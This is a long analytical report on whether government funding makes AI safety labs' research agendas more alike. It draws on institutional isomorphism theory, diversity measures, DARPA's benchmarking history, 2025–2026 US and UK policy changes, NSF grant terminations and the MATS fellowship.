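# Does government funding make AI safety research agendas more alike?

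## What convergence means and how institutional theory explains it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, training leaves them with faults, or a capable system pursues aims its developers never intended. Some researchers test models for dangerous abilities. Others look inside neural networks for the mechanisms behind their behaviour, train models to refuse harmful requests, or work on mathematical theory. Governments have become large funders of this work since 2023, which raises the question of whether the labs they fund come to study the same questions with the same methods. In this report, "lab" means any university group, non-profit or company team outside government. Nobody appears to have measured the effect directly in AI safety, so an answer must rely on theory, evidence from other fields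 and the record of the grant programmes.

The field is broad. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a yearly series, sorts about 800 links to papers and posts into lists. The accompanying website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, gives about 200 links for 2023 and 300 for 2024, though its compilers attribute the increase partly to searching harder. Work is also spread unevenly across problems. The website's page of basic problems, *Orthodox Problems*, lists 24 agendas that bear on the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 that bear on corrigibility, the problem of building a system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

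Variety matters here because nobody knows which of these approaches will work or how hard the problem is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus on how difficult it is to align powerful systems, meaning to get them to act as people intend. It quotes the AI developer Anthropic, which places the task "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". Given that uncertainty, pursuing several approaches insures against the failure of any one of them. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, add that alternatives are worth keeping because different users need different designs and because new ideas often come from unusual combinations of old ones. AI's history also supports keeping alternatives, since many of the key ideas behind deep learning, the technique used in today's systems, date from the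 1950s and 1980s but only succeeded in the 2010s, once suitable hardware and data existed.

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) warns of homogeneous pipelines that are "doomed to success" because tests that resemble the methods used to train a model may miss the faults that training left behind.

Variety also has drawbacks. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, points out that deliberate diversification means backing options that otherwise look worse, and can deprive a field of common standards and economies of scale. So a loss of variety isn't necessarily a mistake, because if one approach is better, labs ought to move toward it.

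### Four things that can become alike

A research agenda consists of the questions a lab works on and the methods it uses. Labs can be alike in one and differ in the other. Two labs may both ask whether a model deceives its users, while one studies the model's outputs and the other its internal representations. *Towards Integrated Alignment* describes a deep split of this kind across the alignment field, with limited communication between the two sides. Labs may also run the same sort of benchmark test on unrelated problems.

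Vocabulary can be a misleading guide to how similar research agendas are. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three concepts of alignment, each tied to its own research programme, and argues that a realistic intervention can advance alignment in one sense and set it back in another. Two grant applications that both promise "alignment" may therefore have little in common. Similar work can also go by different names. The Shallow Review's search for papers found that some academics write "steerability" where others write "alignment".

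Labs can also converge in organisational form, which includes legal status, management structure and reporting routines. A lab can hire a grants officer, write a data management plan and set up an advisory board without changing its experiments.

Convergence here means that the research agendas of different labs become more alike over time. Shared vocabulary or form is at most a hint of this. The distinction matters because vocabulary is the easiest to measure, since a computer program can compare thousands of abstracts in an afternoon. If a ministry's call for proposals uses a new term and every applicant adopts it, the program will register convergence whether or not the applicants' research becomes more alike.

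### Measuring variety

Diversity is a property of a whole collection of projects. Stirling compared how ecologists, economists and others use the idea and found the same three components in every field. Variety, in his narrow sense, is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly the projects are spread across them. Disparity is how different the categories are from each other. None of the three is enough on its own. For example, an ecosystem with twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with somewhat fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals.

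The Simpson index combines the number of topics with their balance. In its most readable form it is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where p₁ is the share of projects on topic 1, and so on. Suppose a field has 20 projects spread evenly over five topics. Each share is 0.2, each square is 0.04, the five squares add up to 0.20, and the index is 0.80. Now let one topic take 12 projects and leave 2 for each of the other four. The shares are 0.6 and four times 0.1, the squares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and the index falls to 0.60. There are still five topics, so a simple count would show no change at all.

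The index is the probability that two projects picked at random, with replacement, fall under different topics. With n topics, its maximum is 1 − 1/n, or 0.80 for five topics.

The index is useful, but its value depends on how papers are categorised. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* page counts papers by what each type of evaluation is meant to detect in a model. Five of its categories hold 34 papers on capabilities in general, 13 on autonomy, 11 on a model's awareness of itself and its situation, 6 on weapons of mass destruction and 5 on progress toward general intelligence. The index for these 69 papers is 0.68. But autonomy is arguably a capability, and moving those 13 papers into the capabilities category lowers the index to 0.50, although the research is the same. Stirling makes the general point that counts and shares depend on how the categories are drawn, which is already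 a judgement about disparity.

Maps of AI safety differ a lot in this respect. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) analyzed which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed papers and found four clusters. The largest centers on trust, accountability and safety assurance, and another centers on cybersecurity. The Shallow Review, which also draws on forum posts and preprints, uses a very different scheme.

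The Rao-Stirling index, which accounts for disparity, is calculated by giving each pair of topics a distance between 0 and 1, multiplying that distance by the two topics' shares, and adding up the results over all ordered pairs. If all distances are 1, it equals the Simpson index, so the five even topics score 0.80 again. If they are slight variations on one theme, with distances of 0.25, they score 0.20. A drawback of the index is that someone has to supply the distances.

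Klinger and colleagues applied measures of this kind to AI preprints posted up to August 2020. They used a statistical model to identify topics in the text and based the distance between topics on how often they appeared in the same paper. Thematic diversity had stagnated in the years before 2020 even as the number of papers grew rapidly, and research involving companies tended to be less diverse than academic research. The data are now old and cover AI as a whole rather than safety, but the same method can be used on safety research. A third measure they used, due to the economist Martin Weitzman, can mislead because it adds up the distances between topics and ignores how much of the work each topic accounts for. A field with nearly all its work on one topic can still score very well if it has a few projects on distant topics, so a funder could keep the score high with a handful of unusual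 grants.

### Labs can converge while the field's mix stays the same

All these figures describe the field. The question about government money concerns the labs in it, and the two can move independently.

Suppose two labs have ten projects each, all theoretical at Lab A and all experimental at Lab B. Both then win grants from a funder that favors combining theory and experiment, and each lab ends up with five theoretical projects and five experimental ones.

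| | Before: theory / experiments | After: theory / experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
| Lab B | 0 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| Field | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |

The Simpson index for the field is 0.50 both before and after the grants, but within each lab it rises from 0 to 0.50. The labs no longer differ from each other. Before the grants, a project drawn at random from one lab was certain to differ in method from one drawn from the other, while afterwards there is an even chance that they match. A study that tracked only the field's topics would show no change.

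Conversely, the field's index can fall even though neither lab has moved toward the other. If lab B shrinks from ten projects to two while lab A stays the same, the index falls from 0.50 to 0.28. A funder can cause this through selection, which means backing labs that already fit its preferences, without redirecting any researchers.

How much the loss in the two-lab case matters depends on why one wanted variety. If the aim was insurance against a dead end, the field is as well covered as before. As a source of new combinations, it may even have gained, since theorists and experimenters now work in the same place. But it may no longer have two groups that judge a problem independently. This last point is conjecture, but the warning about pipelines "doomed to success" is about this sort of loss.

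Labs may also grow alike for reasons unrelated to grants, so without a comparison group, a rise in similarity after funding begins is weak evidence that the funding caused it. For example, Klinger and colleagues review economic models in which researchers crowd into the dominant technology because each gains by doing so, even though everyone would be better off if some kept working on alternatives.

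An experiment with AI agents in place of human researchers gives a small illustration of convergence without grants or funders. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) set teams of five agents to find defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards. Some teams started with no human idea, some with one idea shared by all five agents, and some with a different idea for each agent. Each type of team ran seven times. The experimenters sorted every proposed defence into one of eight families and measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is related to the Simpson index. The teams that started with different ideas converged anyway, and neither kind of guidance improved results. Software agents are a poor stand-in for labs where people have careers and reputations at stake, and agents in one team may well share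 the same habits to begin with.

### DiMaggio and Powell's argument

The standard theory of why organisations grow alike comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited*, an article by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. The title refers to Max Weber's image of bureaucracy as a cage. Weber had traced the spread of bureaucracy to the market economy and the modern state. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that the state and the professions had since become the main causes of that spread.

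Their unit of analysis is the organisational field, which consists of the organisations that make up a recognised area of activity, including funders and regulators as well as the producers of similar work. For AI safety, that would include university groups, non-profits, company teams, government institutes, and the foundations and ministries that fund them. Members need not deal with each other directly, so two labs that have never been in contact can still occupy the same position in the field if they have the same funder and attend the same conferences.

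Isomorphism is the process by which organisations in one field come to resemble each other. In competitive isomorphism, rivalry is fierce and customers or investors punish failure, so the organisations that survive in a niche are similar. Institutional isomorphism doesn't require organisations to fail. They change to look legitimate, to satisfy their funders, or because they can't think of another way to do things. The abstract of DiMaggio and Powell's 2000 reprint of *The iron cage revisited* describes the paradox that rational people make their organisations more similar by trying to change them.

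Institutional theory describes three pressures that make organisations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from law, authority or control of resources that an organisation needs. Normative pressure comes from shared professional training, standards and networks. Cognitive pressure arises when people copy others under uncertainty, which DiMaggio and Powell called mimetic pressure, or when they take one way of working for granted. DiMaggio and Powell also proposed specific hypotheses about these pressures, including about dependence on a single source of money.

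Institutional theory may apply to what a lab studies as well as how it is run. DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 text describes homogeneity in "structure, culture, and output", and a research lab's output is research. The cases behind the theory give mixed evidence on this. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts how DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at WNET, New York's public television station, after cuts to the government funding it relied on. The consultants recommended replacing its many small autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and the station came to look like any other broadcaster. Harrison describes a change in the station's structure but doesn't discuss its programmes.

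DiMaggio's earlier work on New England does concern content. In the mid-nineteenth century, a local hall might offer both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare. Over time the halls standardised their programmes, and popular and elite culture separated. This is the reverse of the two-lab example. Each hall offered a narrower range, halls of the same kind became more alike, and the two kinds became less alike. Whether this counts as convergence depends on which halls one compares, and the same will be true of labs.

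Beckert (2010) notes that research building on the paper has concentrated on how organisations become similar, and much less on how they diverge. Powell came to share some of this concern, and in a later lecture he asked whether similar mechanisms might also produce difference. Because this literature developed to explain similarity, it will contain more examples of it, and so deserves slightly less weight as evidence about research agendas.

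### Whether AI safety meets the conditions

The theory was meant to apply only under certain conditions, which Powell spelled out in a 2023 lecture at the University of Bergen, also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*. If competition is fierce and selection by performance is intense, organisations in a niche become similar for competitive reasons. Otherwise, they may still become more similar if they belong to a well-structured field and face at least one of three pressures: common regulation, ambiguous or unpredictable success, or an active profession.

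Both mechanisms make labs more alike, and which one is responsible depends on how strong selection is. Similarity alone therefore cannot confirm the institutional account. One would want to know whether labs are adopting whatever works or coming to resemble labs with the same funder and the same training.

Selection by performance looks weak in much of AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that there is little data on how advanced systems behave and that ground truth is sparse or missing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* adds that trial and error may not be possible for the gravest risk, losing control of a system more powerful than its makers, because the loss would be irreversible. If Jha and colleagues are right that progress under one concept of alignment can be a setback under another, there is also no agreed scale for ranking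 labs.

This is less true of problems that researchers already understand well. The experiment with automated researchers depended on scores, such as whether a jailbreak defence held up. But scores don't always show which method is better overall. When the experimenters ran two of the resulting methods through Petri, an automated auditing tool, one was far safer than the other on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user. Scores also can't select among organisations unless labs with poor scores lose their funding, and a university group on a three-year grant faces much less pressure than a firm in a market. The condition of weak selection therefore probably holds for research on future systems and holds more loosely for work on familiar failures.

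It is harder to say whether AI safety meets the other condition, a well-structured field. It has a name, a literature that people review every year and funders who advertise for it, but there is also evidence that it is divided. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort the papers into safety (concerned with control of advanced systems and catastrophic risk) and ethics (concerned with fairness, accountability and present harms). Safety made up 44.6 per cent of the papers and ethics 45.9 per cent, with 9.5 per cent mixed. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. That figure rose to 90.7 per cent when they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, which suggests that a small group of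 people provided many of the links between the two communities.

This division may be less clean than it looks. The sorting was based on vocabulary, and 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists, so the headline number may understate how much the two groups share ideas. Even so, the result fits the split between behavioural and representational work that *Towards Integrated Alignment* reports within the alignment field.

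AI safety is arguably several moderately structured fields under one label. The theory depends on dense ties within a community, and Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists. If AI safety is divided this way, the theory predicts convergence within each community but doesn't predict much about convergence between them. Two safety groups with the same public funder should then become more alike sooner than a safety group and a fairness group that also share one.

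## The coercive account: dependence on the state makes labs alike

A lab can't run experiments without money for staff and computing time, so whoever supplies that money can decide which experiments happen without persuading researchers that they are the right ones. If one ministry funds many labs and makes the same demands of each, their research agendas should become more alike. Governments fit this coercive account better than other funders do because they can also use law, security rules and control over official data to influence labs.

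DiMaggio and Powell put the idea into four hypotheses:

- The more an organisation depends on another, the more it will resemble that organisation in structure, climate and "behavioral focus".
- The more centralised an organisation's supply of resources, the more it will change to resemble the organisations that supply it.
- The more a field depends on a single source of support for vital resources, or on several similar sources, the more alike its members will be.
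- The more the organisations in a field deal with agencies of the state, the more alike the whole field will be.

For a lab, "behavioral focus" comes closest to a research agenda. The prediction that a lab will resemble its funder makes more sense for a body such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which does its own research and funds other people's, than for a ministry that runs no experiments. Labs that each become more like the same funder will also become more like one another.

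Suppose one lab gets 70 per cent of its budget from a single ministry, and another gets 35 per cent from each of two ministries that score proposals by the same criteria. If grant dependence means the share of a lab's resources that comes from one funder or from several with the same preferences, both labs have a grant dependence of 70 per cent. Counting only the largest funder would put the second lab at 35 per cent.

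The hypothesis about state agencies covers more than funding. A company team that accepts no grants still deals with the state when it signs a testing agreement or applies for a licence. DiMaggio and Powell didn't test any of their hypotheses in the article, so evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

### What dependence explains

Five years before that article, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik explained much of the same behaviour with their resource dependence theory, which treats power as a feature of a relationship. An organisation depends on a supplier to the extent that it needs the resource, the supplier controls who gets it and how they use it, and no one else can provide it. A professor whose university pays her salary can turn down a grant that would pull her away from the research she wants to do, but a non-profit that pays its whole staff from that grant can't. The non-profit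 may also have some power over the funder if nobody else can do the work.

In this theory, organisations try to manage their dependence by looking for a second supplier, lobbying the one they have, or joining with others in the same position. A lab that takes a ministry's money may therefore try to change the ministry's demands as well as meet them.

In his 2023 lecture, Powell imagined how a reviewer would criticise the article today. The first complaint on his list was that coercive isomorphism "sounds like 'resource dependence'". This complaint points to a gap in the coercive account. Dependence gives a funder power over labs, but the funder could use that power to keep them different, for instance by refusing to fund two projects on the same question. Dependence makes labs more alike only if the funder also wants the same thing from all of them.

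The two theories also differ on what happens when the money stops. If labs comply only because they need the money, they should return to their old work once they find another source. If they have come to see the funder's methods as the proper way to do research, they will keep using those methods.

### Where a grant can change the research

Nobody appears to have traced this process inside AI safety labs, but the steps of an ordinary grant suggest where a funder can change the research rather than just the documents.

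The process starts with a call for proposals, which specifies a technical approach in a directed programme but only a problem in an open call. A lab that works on something else can decide not to apply, describe its existing project in the call's terms, or design a new project to fit. Only designing a new project changes the lab's agenda, though the call can also change the mix of research in the field by determining which projects get funded.

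Eligibility rules mostly affect how a lab is organized. A funder may ask for a registered legal entity, audited accounts or vetted staff, and a lab can supply all of these without changing its research. Rules about partners are an exception, because if every bid needs a company partner, the project takes on questions that companies care about before anyone has written a research plan.

Negotiated milestones probably change what groups research the most. Say a group wants to understand why models deceive their users. A programme manager can't verify "understanding" in month twelve, so they agree on a detector that catches a certain share of deceptive answers on a named test. The group now builds detectors, and if the manager agrees on similar milestones with nine other groups, they build detectors too. Such influence can start before any award, since the Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant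 programme, works with shortlisted applicants.

Labs can usually meet reporting requirements without changing their research, which sociologists call decoupling. Staff count publications, fill in a template and describe their results in the funder's vocabulary. A report affects the research when it has to include a number that the funder will compare across grantees.

The prospect of renewal makes the earlier steps effective. A group that expects to apply again has reason to meet milestones it considers pointless and to choose next year's questions with the funder in mind. A one-off grant creates much less of this pressure, though some funders can also stop paying partway through. By 18 April 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had ended six awards at one university because they no longer matched its priorities. It used a clause in its general conditions, according to the University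 of Minnesota's *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities*.

### DARPA and the common tests

The best precedent in AI involves the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research funder. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstructed DARPA's role from archives, 45 interviews and 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

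DARPA was AI's main funder in the twentieth century, and for decades it asked for little in return. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing work, believed in funding people rather than projects. DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and then made grants of two or three million dollars every year to leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

These groups kept very different agendas, even though their heavy dependence on one state agency, DARPA, should have made them alike. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon modelled human thought. John McCarthy built on formal logic at Stanford, and Marvin Minsky at MIT expected intelligence to emerge from many small interacting modules. McCarthy spoke of "separate empires". The groups did share a belief in programs that manipulate symbols, and DARPA's choice of grantees may have reinforced it. Edward Feigenbaum, who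 trained under Simon and later worked at Stanford, recalled that students of Newell, Simon or Minsky were "in". He also remembered meetings at which 20 or 30 grantees helped the agency plan its next year or two of projects, so the researchers influenced DARPA at least as much as it influenced them.

In the early 1970s, researchers had to justify their projects by their military relevance. Feigenbaum said that what they knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". DARPA staff, he said, found the researchers' attempts so silly that they wrote the justifications themselves and attached them to the proposals. The research carried on, and by his account Stanford's own copies of the proposals never contained the justifications.

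Koch and Peterson cite a history commissioned by DARPA, according to which the agency's programme managers also lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded and went by atmosphere, body language and how much a speaker was sweating. A funder that can't assess the work has formal power over researchers but can't tell which of them are doing what it wants.

This changed in speech recognition. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote in 1969 that the field attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. Apart from one programme between 1972 and 1975, there was little US funding for it until the mid-1980s. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Each team would build a system to transcribe recordings the system had not encountered. The team with the most accurate system would win the grant, and all the teams would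 have to share their methods. DARPA named the arrangement the Common Task Framework, and researchers came to call it benchmarking.

Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from data which words most probably produced a sequence of sounds. BBN won by a small margin. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, recalled that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

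DARPA had tightened its control over every step of the grant. It chose the problem, broke it into measurable tasks, let companies compete against universities, and used scores instead of a manager's impressions to decide who got paid. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but people took part because money was scarce. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes the success of this "common task" approach to DARPA's authority as well as its resources, and argues that the approach encouraged the shift from symbolic AI toward machine learning.

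Methods narrowed less than this account implies, at least at first. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written rules, and predictive accuracy became the main measure of success across AI. But Koch and Peterson found that the range of statistical methods then grew. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all had supporters in the 1990s and 2000s, partly because theorists and peer reviewers still valued other qualities, such as learning from few examples.

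Deep learning came to dominate AI research only after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. By then technology companies were displacing government as the field's main funder. Koch and Peterson put US government spending on AI research in 2022 at more than $6 billion, against at least $20 billion from Google, Microsoft and Meta. DARPA did much to make labs measure success in the same way, but it was much less responsible for that later dominance.

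Koch and Peterson's publication data begin in 1993, so their account of the 1987 and 1988 contests rests on interviews and documents. Their account also doesn't show how many rule-based researchers switched methods and how many lost their place to newcomers. They describe an influx of statistical approaches, which suggests that newcomers replaced at least some rule-based researchers.

### Did the winning methods spread because they worked?

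A simpler explanation for the spread of statistical methods is that they transcribed speech better. Interactive AI Magazine, previewing an article by Wayne and the linguist Mark Liberman, credits DARPA with breakthroughs in language technology and attributes them to numerical targets, multiyear funding and common tasks, along with growing datasets and computing power. On this reading, DARPA tested methods fairly and labs converged on the one that performed best. This would be competitive isomorphism, and a funder that kept paying for the weaker method would only have delayed it. Wayne ran the programme and has reason to think well of it, but the 1988 result is hard to dismiss.

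Critics of benchmarks can point to *Position* (2026), which cites evidence that a model's apparent superiority often depends more on the test set than on the method, and that random variation between runs can exceed reported gains. This evidence is a good reason to distrust a small lead like BBN's in 1987, but a much weaker reason to distrust a decisive win over more competitors a year later.

A better objection is that DARPA chose what to measure. Word accuracy was a crude score that didn't account for meaning, idiom or how common a word was. A contest that rewarded explanation, or learning from little data, might have had a different winner. Performance can explain why hidden Markov models beat rules on DARPA's test, but so many labs were taking that test because of DARPA's money and authority.

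Even that wasn't entirely coercion. Many groups joined the contests without DARPA funding because taking part had become valuable in itself. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, argues that the research communities that formed around shared data and frequent meetings were critical to the change. Conferences later ran their own competitions without DARPA, and top scores became almost a requirement for publishing at the main venues. If labs had only been complying, they would have stopped once they no longer needed DARPA's money. The fact that they continued fits the institutional account better than resource dependence, although they may also have kept the tests because they found them useful.

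AI safety could be more vulnerable to a funder's choice of test than speech recognition was. Anyone who knows the language can check a transcript, but in research on future systems, methods are only weakly selected by performance. A government's test could therefore decide which methods survive without showing that they work, though this is conjecture.

### Political priorities since 2025

DARPA's managers wanted better speech recognition, but governments can also use their agencies to pass on political priorities, as the British and American governments both did in AI in 2025.

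In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that the government explicitly ruled out continuing to focus on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation through AI, so the institute's stated remit changed along with its name. But there is no evidence so far that any lab outside government changed a project as a result.

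In the US, the change that March was to partnership agreements. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works with outside scientists under cooperative research agreements. Smith (2025), drawing on a report in Wired, reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners. It also told them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", whereas the earlier agreement had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners by April.

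An instruction about priorities concerns the content of research, but no experiment is known to have changed, only the wording of the agreements. The episode is also a better test of the hypothesis about dealings with state agencies than of the one about dependence on money, because the agreements weren't grants.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later in 2025, and in May 2026 NIST also dropped "Safety" from its consortium's name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium had more than 280 member organisations when NIST first announced it in 2023. NIST justifies the new direction by citing a 2025 executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan.

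The consortium will focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and will promote American technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). But its task groups include one on testing and evaluation and one on annotation for AI risks. Members already testing models could probably continue under the new name. If they did, anyone who tracked only the word "safety" would wrongly conclude that they had stopped.

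Both governments moved away from research on fairness and social harms. If labs follow them, safety labs could become more alike, and the gap between safety and ethics research could widen. There is no direct evidence yet for either effect.

The NSF's grant terminations went further because they cut off money for projects already under way. COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* reports that by 21 May 2025 the agency had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, including 839 in STEM education. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) links the terminations to priorities the NSF announced on 18 April, and says nearly 200 were part of a wider termination of Harvard's grants. In June 2025, a federal court in California ordered the agency to reinstate some awards. Reinstating a grant doesn't necessarily restore the research, and the NSF has since had to address what happens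 when a reinstated project has suffered long delays or its lead researcher has left the institution.

It is unclear whether any of the terminated awards were for AI safety. *NSF Summary*, by the grant-disruption tracker Grant Witness, shows 85 terminations in computer and information science, worth $44.6 million, out of 1,043 in all. Most AI safety awards would probably fall in this category, but the table doesn't separate them from work on networks and ordinary software. Grant Witness (2026) also found that the NSF had not updated its own public list since June 2025.

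One of the terminated grants did concern AI. Miller and Zimmer report in *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards* that Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost funding for research on AI literacy. She had thought this grant was "totally safe" and received no official explanation, but she suspected that the word "misinformation" in the abstract was to blame. Researchers who share her suspicion may stop studying misinformation, or may only stop using the word.

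Some of the cuts seem to have had little to do with research topics. At the University of California, Los Angeles, the NSF suspended six grants from Robust Intelligence, a programme that funds AI research, and six from Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. But Grant Witness' *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value* lists 11 in magnetospheric physics, more than in any other programme. Grant Witness interprets 18 suspensions at Berkeley in April 2026 as an attempt to target the university or the wider University of California, whose faculty had successfully challenged earlier terminations in court. A lab can't avoid such cuts by changing its research questions, so the cuts give it no reason to become more like other labs.

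## The normative account: shared training and peer review make labs alike

A ministry that employs no machine learning researchers can't tell a good AI safety proposal from a bad one, so it asks researchers who can to review applications. These reviewers may have trained in the same places as the applicants, and they read the same papers. If they also agree on what good research looks like, the labs that win grants will be alike whichever ministry is paying. On this normative account, a government grant matters mainly because it lets members of the profession decide whose research goes ahead.

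The coercive account implies that a lab's research agenda should change when its funder does. On the normative account, a lab that has never taken a government grant should still resemble labs that have, if it hires from the same places. Two ministries with different aims should also fund similar work if they consult the same reviewers.

### Credentials and networks

DiMaggio and Powell state the idea as two hypotheses. The first is that the more an organisation relies on academic credentials in choosing its managers and staff, the more it will become like other organisations in its field. The second is that the more professionalised a field is, the more alike its organisations will become. A field is professionalised, roughly, to the extent that its practitioners control who may enter, what training they need and what counts as good work.

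Norms spread partly through training. People who learned the same methods from the same teachers tend to approach new problems the same way, so labs that hire them get similar research without anyone asking for it. Norms also spread through professional networks. Researchers learn what their colleagues currently admire when they meet at conferences, review each other's papers and change jobs.

Harrison describes one of the observations behind the theory. Powell used to see colourfully dressed students go into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes. Nobody had ordered them to change, but they knew what interviewers would expect. That change was temporary, whereas a doctoral student who picks a thesis topic because employers hire for it has made a much bigger one, and only changes of that kind matter for research agendas.

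Taken literally, the hypothesis about credentials predicts little convergence in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that has largely done without the usual academic practices. Many researchers publish on preprint servers or the online forum LessWrong without waiting for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

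But other researchers' trust can substitute for a degree. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. So normative pressure in AI safety probably works more through personal acquaintance than formal qualifications.

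*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the field's shared ideas spread through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Government grants aren't among these channels. According to the abstract of a talk on the same research at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, members of this community now work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. This matters for the normative account because a government looking for expert advice will often be asking people who already share a set of ideas. However, the research describes how ideas spread and doesn't measure how similar experiments became.

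### Fellowships and people who change jobs

The best-documented training route is MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 papers, and says 75 per cent of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier announcement, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, reported 446 fellows and put the share at about 80 per cent. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, the programme is moving to three fellowships a year.

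Its alumni have gone to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, to UK AISI, and to Coefficient Giving, a large private funder of AI safety. Its mentors come from many of the same organisations. One alumnus, Joseph Bloom, now heads model transparency at UK AISI. Another, Thomas Larsen, is a guest manager at a grant-making fund. The programme has therefore trained safety researchers, people who advise the state on their research, and people who help decide who gets funded.

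About 2,200 people applied to MATS for its summer 2026 cohort, and it made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants. In its experimental research track, research skills made up half of an applicant's overall score, technical ability 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. If scores run from 0 to 10, a researcher from a distant field who scores 8 for research skills would have that cut to 4.8, which lowers their overall score by 1.6 points. This is a reasonable way to find people who can be productive within three months, but it also favours applicants who already resemble people in the field.

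That cohort was also the first for which MATS reviewed applications centrally. Previously, each mentor's group had reviewed its own. A common admissions standard should make entrants more alike. However, mentors still rank the finalists, and the 120 fellows don't all learn from the same few teachers. Each fellow works closely with one of around 100 mentors, who disagree with each other.

Even fellows with the same mentor can end up doing different work. MATS profiles four alumni mentored by Evan Hubinger, who is now at Anthropic. Hobbhahn went on to run Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' models. Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, which studies how abilities develop inside a model during training. Nina Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein both joined Anthropic. Panickssery's best-known paper from the fellowship is about steering a model by altering its internal activations, while Treutlein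 works on stress-testing alignment. Four alumni whom the programme chose to advertise are weak evidence, and founders probably have more distinctive agendas than most alumni. But if fellows simply adopted their mentor's agenda, these four careers would be more alike.

When MATS asked its alumni in 2025 what they had gained from the fellowship, 32 named greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, but the three answers about reputation and contacts total 75 mentions, as one would expect if the fellowship works partly as a credential. Only 123 alumni replied, and according to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to do so.

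None of these figures separates the effect of training from the effect of selection. People who compete for a place at MATS already want to work on AI safety, and many would have found another way in. A fair test would compare applicants who narrowly got an offer with those who narrowly missed one, to see whether the first group's later research is more similar to other fellows' work. With 2,200 applicants there should be enough near misses to try it, but no such comparison appears to be public.

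Senior researchers carry habits between employers too. According to Transformer, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (where METR began as a project), and then became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for UK AISI, where he became chief scientist, and has since moved on to start a non-profit, first called Sequent and later renamed Resolution.

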